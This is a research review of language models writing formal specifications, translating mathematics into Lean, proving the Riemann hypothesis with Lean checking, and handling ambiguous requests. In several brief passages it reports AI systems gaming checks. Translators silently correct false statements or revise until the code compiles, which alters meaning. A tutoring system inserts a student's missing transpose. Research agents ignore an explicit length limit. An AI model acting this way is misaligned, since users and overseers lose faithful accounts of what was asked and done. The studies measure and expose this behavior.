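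There is also evidence of success that copying can't explain. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that language models wrote postconditions (checks on a function's output) from descriptions in ordinary language. These caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. The paper concludes that the specifications encode "real semantic understanding". A check that merely repeated a faulty program's behavior would not have caught its bug, so the models must have drawn on the descriptions. But the checks missed most of the bugs, and a check can catch a bug without capturing everything the function should do.

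### Agents that test their own specifications

The SysMoBench results above mostly come from models that write a specification with few chances to correct it. An agent can read the whole project, run the software and compare its behavior with the specification. Specula, the agent that later got full marks for agreement with the code on SysMoBench, works this way. It reads the code, documentation and bug reports, then writes a TLA+ model of the system and a list of properties that should always hold (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026). It records the software's behavior and checks that the model allows that behavior. A model checker then looks for ways to violate the properties, and Specula tries to reproduce each violation in the real program.

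Neither check would be enough alone. An agent that only had to match the recordings could write a model that allowed everything, and language models do look for such shortcuts. But such a model would also allow states that violate the properties, so the model checker would find violations that don't occur in the real program. When the checks disagree, Specula has to work out whether the model, the properties or the software is wrong.

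The researchers used it on 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and Etcd, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the underlying model. It found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the actual code. The team reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Many of the bugs depend on the order in which a particular program performs its steps, so a specification recited from a textbook could hardly have produced this result. The result doesn't show that every part of the specifications is right, since an error in a part that led to no violation could easily go unnoticed. But the confirmed bugs are strong evidence that agents built on language models can write useful specifications of real software.

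Cheng and colleagues nevertheless think that models without such checks will keep making mistakes, and that better models alone are unlikely to fix this. One of their examples shows that matching the code isn't enough either. In the Raft protocol, servers keep copies of a log, and an entry counts as committed once a majority of them have saved it to permanent storage. MongoDB's version can treat an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory, which is faster, but a power failure could erase the entry. An agent that relied on the textbook version of Raft would call this a bug, while one that treated the code as correct would accept it along with real bugs.

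Specula searched the project's revision history and found the change that had introduced this behavior. It concluded that the developers had deliberately given up the stronger guarantee, so it wrote a weaker rule that a server never reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log. The code alone might not have shown whether the behavior was a deliberate compromise or a mistake.

This also affects how to read the figure of 249 bugs. The researchers say there were no false positives because Specula reproduced every bug, but reproducing a behavior shows only that the program does it. Developers have confirmed 68 of the bugs, which is better evidence that those behaviors were unwanted. The team has not yet reported 160 of the others to the developers.

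## How faithfully language models formalize mathematical statements

Definitions settle what mathematical terms such as "prime number" stand for, whereas software engineers have to find out what their terms stand for in a particular lock, server or aircraft. Mathlib, the main library for the formal language Lean, already contains precise definitions for much of undergraduate mathematics. When a language model mistranslates a mathematical statement, we can therefore mostly rule out *reference* and look for the cause in *composition*, *entailment* or the author's *intent*. That makes mathematics the cleanest test of autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it preserves the original's meaning, including any errors.

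### What Lean certifies

Take the statement "If a, b and c are real numbers with a > b and b > c, then a > c." In Lean it becomes:

`theorem transitivity (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c) : a > c := by sorry`

The parentheses declare three real numbers and two assumptions, "a > c" is the conclusion, and the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. At this stage Lean checks only that the statement is well formed, for example that it compares numbers with numbers. If the model had written "c > a" as the conclusion, the statement would be false but would still compile.

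Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check every step of a supplied proof. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that a translated theorem and its proof should have. Lean can certify that the code is valid and that the proof has no gaps, but a human or AI judge must decide whether the formal theorem means the same as the original and whether the formal proof follows the original argument.

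### Statements that compile but say something else

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid formal statements are also faithful. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

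The main system, an agent based on GPT-5.2, could get a first draft from a specialized model, search Mathlib and the web, and read Lean's error messages. It produced a valid statement in 87.2% of cases, but the judges accepted only 57.7%.

Three reviewers then examined all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the test. The majority judged 54 to be wrong and 13 to be faithful. An expert checked a sample of 70 accepted translations and agreed that 67 were faithful. These figures suggest that the agent translated about 61% of the statements faithfully. The two judges agreed with the human majority in 54 of 59 cases on the output of another system, Harmonic's Aristotle.

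One of the confirmed errors concerns *composition*. In the textbook, an analytic function (one with a complex derivative) has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it maps every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition introduced a loop in the domain but never used it again. It required only that some loop that can shrink this way exist, and a loop that stays at a single point always qualifies. The formal statement therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with zero removed.

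Another error shows that definitions don't settle *reference* completely. The original statement says that if a nonempty set of real n × n matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The textbook leaves implicit that the matrices have inverses. In Lean, however, a function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets all the conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The human reviewers disagreed about this translation, scoring it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

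The researchers also switched the agent's tools on and off. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 valid statements, of which the judges accepted 45. With Lean's error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. The error messages led to many more accepted statements, but the accepted share of valid statements fell from 83% to 63%. An agent that keeps editing until Lean reports no errors can change the statement's meaning. When the agent had these messages, the judges accepted 83% of the results it finished in one or two steps, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Some of this difference must come from harder statements taking longer, but a high number of steps is still a useful warning sign.

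Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*LEAN-GAP*, 2026) found a similar gap on the 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, got at least part of 95.5% of them to compile, but a model judge rated 51.2% of its files faithful. Nobody calibrated that judge against experts, so its score is only a rough guide. Some exercises are questions rather than claims. One is to find the order of each element of a small group, and GPT-5 turned it into a theorem that already contained the answers. Whether that theorem is faithful depends on what the translation is for.

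### When the translator is better than its judge

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these results. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini-2.5-Pro was no longer available.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | both |
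| GPT-5.2 agent with all tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | both |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 only |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 only |

Under GPT-5.2 alone, the score for a single attempt by GPT-5.2 is 20.7%, so the change of judges explains almost none of the improvement.

The true rate for the new models is probably higher than 83%. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their valid translations, but a further review classified only four of these as translation errors. The review attributed most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2, which in one case had scored two essentially identical translations 10 and 2. The rest involved textbook statements that were false or unclear as written. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of this review, so it was judging some of its own translations, and the procedure had missed about one error in six on earlier translations.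 However, there is also evidence of inconsistent grading that doesn't depend on a reviewer, since Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

A simple calculation explains why a rejection means less when the translator is good. Let e be the share of valid translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

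e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose f and m are both 10%, so that 10% of faithful translations are rejected and 10% of unfaithful ones are accepted. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of the rejections are real errors, and anyone who counts every rejection as an error will badly underrate the translator.

Nobody has reviewed the new models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so their overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The clearest of the four errors would be hard for a person to spot. Claude had to count the different groups with n elements, but Lean, without warning, compared them using its standard multiplication for the numbers below n instead of each group's own operation. All the groups with n elements therefore counted as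 the same, although there are two different groups with four elements.

Research mathematics is harder to translate because it often needs concepts that Mathlib lacks. Jana and colleagues cite the ShadowBench test, on which the best agent's translations compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements but matched the meaning of only 11.2%.

### Statements that are false on purpose

Nearly all textbook statements are true, so a translator can do well on them by writing down the nearest true statement. Doing this would be harmful in a tool that checks reasoning, because the tool's purpose is to find false steps. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested translators on false statements as well.

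They took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and had a model make a small change to each step that turned it false. They then looked for two kinds of failure:

- *Error induction*: a valid step becomes a false formal statement.
- *Silent correction*: an invalid step becomes a true formal statement.

An automatic prover tried to prove each translation and its negation. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator must have changed the meaning, and no one has to judge how similar the two statements are. The method depends on the altered steps being false. A panel of models judged that 97.8% of them were, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed.

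The false statement about powers of three, which Tolmach and Klaus used as a warning to software engineers, comes from this study. The original step had the correct value, 45, and the altered one has 51. Whether the altered step is true in Lean depends on the type of x:

| Type of x | Formal statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| real number | if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | false, since x ≈ 1.465 gives 5 and then 45 |
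| natural number | if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | true, since no natural number x gives 5 |

Kimina, a small model trained for autoformalization, used the natural numbers when it translated the step with the false conclusion, but the real numbers when it translated the correct step with 45. The premise was the same both times, so the false conclusion seems to have caused the change of type. Every symbol in the formula itself matches the original, so a reader who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong.

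Cornish and colleagues tested four specialized translators and four general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All the specialized translators often corrected errors silently, while the general models did this much less often. Goedel, the specialized translator that handled correct steps best, also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. The likely reason is that developers train specialized translators to produce statements that Lean can prove, and a faithful translation of a false statement has no proof.

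Cruder alterations, such as changing one number at random, raised the share of Goedel's translations that the prover could prove by another 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is because obvious errors are easier to detect and correct. But crude changes sometimes leave a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", so part of the increase may not come from silent correction.

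The test can show that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. A system that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

The specialized translators removed the author's error from the statement, whereas GPT-5.5, when given faulty C programs, sometimes copied the programmer's error into the specification. Both are failures of *intent*, because the author or programmer needed to learn about the error.

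### Mistakes that Lean will not let anyone write

Unlike FaithformBench, which uses artificial errors, *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) deals with errors made by students. It presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, checks each step, and reports back in ordinary language. The study had 23 participants from a university linear algebra course. According to experts, the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (nearly 19%).

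In twelve of these cases, the student had made a small slip that Lean could not express. For example, a student who forgets to transpose a matrix may end up multiplying a 3 × 2 matrix by a 3 × 4 one. This product is undefined, so Lean rejects any statement that contains it. The system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong, but it also kept revising its translation until it compiled, and the easiest way to make it compile was to add the missing transpose. An agent that formalizes a customer's requirements in the same way could remove a contradiction before anyone had asked the customer about it.

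In other cases the student had been vague, and the system chose a stronger claim than the student had meant.

Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy in LeanSide, which translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language without using what the student wrote, and shows the result next to the original step. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but their judgments matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. A customer could check a formal requirement in the same way, though the students had the advantage of having just written each step and knowing what it was supposed to say.

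### A theorem that hides behind its definitions

In a large project, the main theorem may be so short that a reader learns nothing from it alone. OpenAI has published Lean projects for 173 mathematical manuscripts. In one project, the main theorem reads, apart from technical details, "theorem main : MainStatement". Its meaning depends on the definition of MainStatement, which uses other definitions, which in turn use others.

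*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from a theorem and collects only the definitions its meaning depends on. In this project, the program kept 24 of 4,550 declarations. A language model then compared the theorem and these definitions with an ordinary-language description of the result.

The manuscript claims that there is a *two-dimensional* shape, built from points, edges and triangles, with certain unusual properties. None of the 24 declarations limits the dimension, so a solid with those properties, built from tetrahedra, would also satisfy the formal theorem. Like a weak specification, the theorem is easier to satisfy than the claim it is meant to capture. OpenAI's own notes disclose the omission. But when Shen and colleagues gave the Astra model the whole project, it reported that the theorem matched the claim. Its review concentrated on the proof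 and overlooked the missing condition.

This review covered 201 main results from the 173 projects. It is preliminary and gives no overall error rate. It relied mostly on descriptions in the projects' own comments, which nobody had checked against the manuscripts. The case still shows that a reviewer, human or model, who reads only the final theorem can miss a condition that the paper's claim depends on.

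### An easier reading of an Erdős problem

If a source is worded loosely, a translation can follow it exactly and still miss what mathematicians wanted to know. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems and stated some of them differently in different places. Problem 124 in a well-known online collection is an example.

Erdős stated a problem about sets of whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether, for any such set, every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. The answer may depend on whether 1 counts as a power (d⁰ = 1). In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three coauthors excluded 1 and required that the bases have no common factor.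 Elsewhere Erdős stated the problem without the common-factor requirement, and it is unclear whether he meant to exclude 1.

In late 2025, Aristotle proved in Lean that the answer is yes if 1 is allowed. That version is easy to prove. If the powers of all the bases are listed in increasing order and N is any number in the list, then the powers of each base d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Summed over all the bases, this gives at least N − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So no number in the list exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1. Since the list begins with 1, adding its numbers in order never leaves a gap in the possible sums, so every whole number is a sum of powers from the list.

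Without the 1s, the argument fails at the first step, because the smallest power is at least 3 and has no terms before it. If all the bases are even, no sum can be odd, which is why the 1996 version needs its extra condition. Aristotle's proof didn't settle that version. Lean correctly checked entailment for the statement it received, but the intent behind a sentence that a mathematician had written decades earlier remained uncertain.

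### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes

AI has now proved major theorems, including the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof in a short note on his website. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes the note's central claim: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

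A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The communities had answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recently proposed for proofs of this kind.

The first was whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude had not written it. It was already part of Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in print more than a year before. In ordinary notation it says:

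If ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Most textbooks omit the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary number there, and the condition ensures that this number can't affect whether the statement is true. The agent's statement about matrices lacked this kind of care. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that because the statement about the zeta function already existed, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.

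The remaining checks were mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. The communities put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

This is very strong evidence about *entailment*. A single invalid step in the 17 million lines would have made the checkers reject the proof, and the system could not have copied it from earlier text, because no earlier proof existed. A system that includes a language model can therefore work out consequences of definitions that mathematicians had failed to work out for more than 160 years. It is hard to see how Titus's Statistical Hypothesis could explain this unless "statistics" includes mathematical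 reasoning.

However, Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres cites, and Lean was there to reject bad steps. We can therefore tell from the proof that the three together could find and remove the errors, but not how often Claude's steps were invalid.

It also tells us little about translating new statements. Claude must have written an enormous number of intermediate statements on the way to the theorem, but none had to be faithful to anything a person had said. A badly chosen one would only have been useless, or true but irrelevant, and Claude could have tried another. People had already written and checked the only statement that had to match human mathematics.

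Other recent successes followed the same division of labor to varying degrees. In 2026, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Jana and colleagues report that mathematicians supplied the formal statements Claude had to prove, and they cite an expert review that found Claude good at repairing proofs but poor at designing definitions. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* reports that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean.

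Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, its terms have had fixed meanings for over a century, and specialists examined it long before anyone's proof depended on it. By contrast, a specification for new software may contain hundreds of statements that nobody has formalized before, using terms the project has only recently invented. Lee and colleagues had two mathematicians approve each of the 430 exercises they have released so far, and found this checking the most time-consuming part of the work, even though the exercises covered standard textbook algebra.

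## How language models handle ambiguous requests

A customer who asks for software has usually stated only part of what they want, and may not have thought about the rest. Suppose the customer writes to whoever maintains a server, which may be a language model: "Every night, delete old log files and temporary files." The request is unclear in three ways:

- *Ambiguity* means that the words have several distinct readings. "Old" may apply to both kinds of file or only to the logs, so a temporary file from an hour ago survives on one reading and not on the other.
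- *Vagueness* means that a term has no sharp boundary. A two-year-old log is old and this morning's isn't, but nothing in English settles the question for a log from three weeks ago.
- *Underspecification* means that the request leaves some cases undecided. It doesn't mention old logs that an auditor still needs.

The customer presumably knows which files "old" was meant to cover, so one question resolves the ambiguity. The vague term needs a cutoff, and 30 days may do as well as 28. The customer may not have an answer yet about the auditor, because the case never occurred to them. The earlier rule about three failed logins is closer to underspecification than to ambiguity, because it has one meaning but leaves out the time period. Researchers often use "ambiguous" for all three problems, and most of the recent tests on software are about missing requirements.

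### Recognizing more than one reading

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies ambiguity by its effect on entailment. For example, "A temporary file from an hour ago will be gone tomorrow" follows from one reading of the server request but not from the other. The paper's benchmark, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. When GPT-4 wrote out the possible readings, crowd workers judged 32% of them correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

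That result comes from a 2023 model and is now mainly of historical interest. The definition is still useful because it turns a question about language into a search for a case where the readings differ.

### How people settle what they mean

In conversation, people build common ground by checking that they have understood each other and correcting each other when they haven't. Researchers call remarks that do this "grounding acts."

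| Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Clarification | "Do you mean all the temporary files or just the old ones?" |
| Follow-up | "Should I also send you a list of the deleted files?" |
| Acknowledgment | "OK, I see." |
| Repair | "No, I meant old logs and all the temporary files." |

Putting "OK" in front of a question is one way to tell whether it is a follow-up or a clarification. "OK. Should I also send you a list?" sounds natural because the speaker has understood and is moving on, while "OK. Do you mean all of them?" sounds odd.

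*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people who were giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a charitable donation. At each of the person's turns in a conversation, the model received the conversation so far and wrote its own next turn. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain a clarification, follow-up or acknowledgment. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns, and the model did so in 0.6%.

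In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analyzed logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat and found that users clarified three times as often as the models and asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions. However, this compares people who want help with systems that provide it. In a third set of conversations, a person played the assistant and clarified in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models. The tasks differed, so the matching rates don't show that the models clarified enough, but they weaken the threefold difference as evidence that the models clarified too little.

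Users corrected or restated their instructions in roughly 23% of turns with a model, compared with about 7% when a person played the assistant. These problems also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of conversations began with such a message, and after one such message, there was a 30% chance that the next would be another.

Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages. They trained a small model to predict from the first message whether the user would later need to clarify, correct or add something, and selected the clearest cases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% that guessing would give. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but took the right initiative, such as asking a clarifying question, in only about 2% of the other cases. The standard is debatable, since a model must ask a clarifying question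 after "What causes tailbone pain?" to be marked right, though a general answer is also useful.

### Whether coding agents notice what is missing

Requests for software often lack information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 badly underspecified problem reports from open-source projects and found six kinds of gap, the most common of which appeared in 65% of the reports. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested whether models notice such gaps by removing information from similar reports. The models had difficulty telling complete reports from incomplete ones, but when they asked the user, they performed up to 74% better than when they worked alone.

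Current models can ask useful questions when someone tells them to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by a model that knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help and pass every acceptance test. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 tasks, and the weakest completed 39.

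For two of the models, the researchers also varied what the agent knew:

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The scores without questions are weak evidence of understanding, because passing the tests required details that nobody could guess, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. The difference between the last two rows is more informative, because it shows that both models could build many programs that they failed to build when they had to find out the requirements themselves.

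They seem to have missed these requirements mainly by not asking the right questions. After the conversation with the client, each model answered written questions about what the client wanted. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the nine models got it wrong only 2.8% to 6.4% of the time. But Li and colleagues told the agents to ask questions, so the study doesn't show whether they would ask unprompted. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) likewise scores the recovery of unstated requirements separately from planning and coding, since a failed program doesn't show which step went wrong.

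Sometimes asking can't help because the customer doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again." The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge shoppers twice. The owner doesn't want that, but hasn't seen the records.

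In 100 recorded sessions with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project itself. The researchers then built 64 tasks in which the user knows at most two of five requirements and the agent can discover the rest from files, records or experiments. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full one.

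Instructing these agents to treat the request as evidence about the goal raised their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with agents told to follow it literally. The remaining failures came mostly from not using the available evidence. Some agents never opened the decisive record, and others fixed the one incident the user had reported but not its cause. In the payment example, an agent might refund one customer and leave the retry module as it was. The missing information is domain knowledge in Jackson's sense (D rather than R), and the agent is better placed than the customer to find it.

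### Confirmation by example

Dalrymple and colleagues' idea of asking customers about cases on which two specifications differ also works for ordinary programs. TiCoder, a system from Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, asks such questions before the user sees any code. In their example, a programmer wants a function that checks whether a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". One round goes as follows:

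1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. Some candidates accept "aa_bb_cc" and others reject it.
3. TiCoder asks the programmer whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc".
4. The programmer says no, because they want exactly two sequences of letters.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that accept it.

Next, TiCoder might show the programmer a test that uses "aa_bb". If the programmer says yes, the test is added to a permanent record of what the function should do. The programmer can also reply that a test makes no sense, such as one that takes the square root of −4 in a program meant only for positive numbers.

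To keep the number of questions small, TiCoder prefers tests that divide the candidates evenly. If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is

min(a, b) / max(a, b)

With ten candidates, a test that splits them evenly scores 1, and either answer eliminates five. A test that splits them nine to one scores about 0.11, and the more likely answer may eliminate only one. A test on which all ten agree scores 0, so there is no reason for TiCoder to ask about it.

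Within five questions, TiCoder raised the share of problems for which the first suggested program was correct by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models and two sets of problems. In this experiment, the questions were answered using the correct solution instead of a real user, so every answer was right. The gain came from catching ordinary programming errors as well as misread requests. In a separate study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge generated code correctly and reported less mental effort. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on the method, tested it only with simulated users.

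For the server request, a temporary file from an hour ago would be a good test. But if every candidate program keeps recent temporary files, that test scores 0 and the customer never sees it. The method can reveal a misunderstanding only if at least one candidate follows the other reading.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asks about everything is also a nuisance. A simple rule is to ask when

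p · c > q

where p is the probability that the assistant has chosen the wrong reading, c is the cost of acting on it, and q is the cost of the question. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind, which Eric Horvitz applied to user interfaces in 1999, could guide language models.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that "old" covers both the logs and the temporary files, and a 30% chance that it covers only the logs. Asking the customer takes two minutes of their time. If the assistant keeps the recent temporary files and this is wrong, someone spends five minutes changing the program. The expected time lost is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, which is less than two, so the assistant should go ahead without asking.

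If the probabilities are reversed, the customer probably wants all temporary files gone. But if the assistant deletes them all and is wrong, it may destroy the files of an overnight job that takes four hours to repeat. The expected loss is 0.3 × 240 = 72 minutes, far more than a question would take. The assistant could instead keep the recent files, although the customer probably didn't mean that. This would lose 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 minutes on average, so asking is still better. If changing the program took only two minutes instead of five, the average loss would be 1.4 minutes, and the assistant should keep the recent files without asking. The assistant should therefore compare asking with the action that would lose the least time on average, which isn't always the one that follows the most likely reading.

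An assistant can't apply the rule unless it represents both readings. If it has only one, its estimate of p is zero, and so is p · c, even when the wrong reading would destroy the company's data. It could follow a general habit of asking before it deletes anything, but then it would ask just as often about clear requests. To apply the rule, it also needs some idea of the costs, which may depend on facts outside the request, such as whether any jobs run overnight.

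### Why models answer instead of asking

A skeptic would say that models don't ask what an ambiguous request means because they represent only one reading of it. In this view, they produce the continuation that most often followed similar phrases in the training text. Another explanation is that models can represent both readings, but training has rewarded them for answering instead of asking.

Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found evidence for the second explanation. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then on pairs of answers ranked by preference. The first stage had no measurable effect on whether the model's grounding acts came at the same points as a person's, while the second made the match steadily worse. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. But the match was already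 poor before the second stage, so preference training can't explain all of the difference.

Reluctance to ask is only part of the problem. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions in the emotional support conversations raised follow-up questions from 11% to 42% of its turns, well above the 28% for people. Their placement still matched people's poorly, and the placement of clarifications matched no better than before. On RIFTS, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 54% when given the forecasting model's guidance on when to ask and which kind of question to use, indicating that much of its difficulty lay in recognizing when to ask. This score is probably inflated because the same forecasting method had selected the test cases.

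These older models seem to have had both problems. The SWE-Clar results make the skeptical account harder to defend for current models, because the agents' questions recovered more than half of the performance they lost by starting with an incomplete request. But the agents could have achieved part of that success by following a standard checklist about inputs, outputs and error messages, without representing what a particular client might mean.

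A better experiment would vary the ambiguity and the stakes separately. "Delete temporary files and old log files" reorders the original request so that "old" clearly applies only to the logs. If a model asks about recent temporary files only after the original wording, it is responding to the second reading and not just to the topic. Researchers could then present the original request for a test machine and for a hospital's server. A model that weighs both readings should ask more often for the hospital's server, whereas a model with a single reading would at most become more cautious about both wordings. Changing the activations that seem to encode the second reading, as researchers did with the Othello board, would show whether the model's question depends on them.

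### Tasks that a program can check

A program can check whether code passes a test, but it can't check whether the code does what a customer meant unless someone has recorded what that was. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checkable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, models may keep improving at *composition* and *entailment*, where proof checkers and test programs supply feedback, while *intent* falls further behind.

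Their main evidence is a study that Kapoor helped lead, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the weaknesses, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also ignored explicit instructions, such as the limit on the paper's length. A second run of one question with another model had similar problems.

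The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two cases. The study also measured performance at only one point in time, so it can support the claim that a gap exists but not that it is growing.

More evidence of a gap comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Showing that the gap is growing would require measuring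 performance on both kinds of task on a common scale over time. METR measures progress on checkable tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and there is no obvious equivalent for the quality of a research idea.

For software requests, the division is less fixed than claimed. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both set the requirements before the agent started, so that part of a customer's intent could be checked. Developers can use such tasks for training as well as testing, and reward an agent for discovering a requirement that the request left out. However, the simulated client in SWE-Clar has complete, unchanging requirements and answers every question honestly. Real customers often change their minds when they see the program, and the parties to a contract may prefer to leave a term unclear.

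## How language models negotiate the meaning of an agreement

The parties to an agreement have to settle its meaning together, whereas a customer can clarify an unclear request by answering one question. The parties must attach the same meaning to the same words, although each may gain from a different reading. A buyer and a supplier may even choose a vague term such as "reasonable notice", because arguing over the number of days could keep them from reaching a deal.

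### Two ships named Peerless

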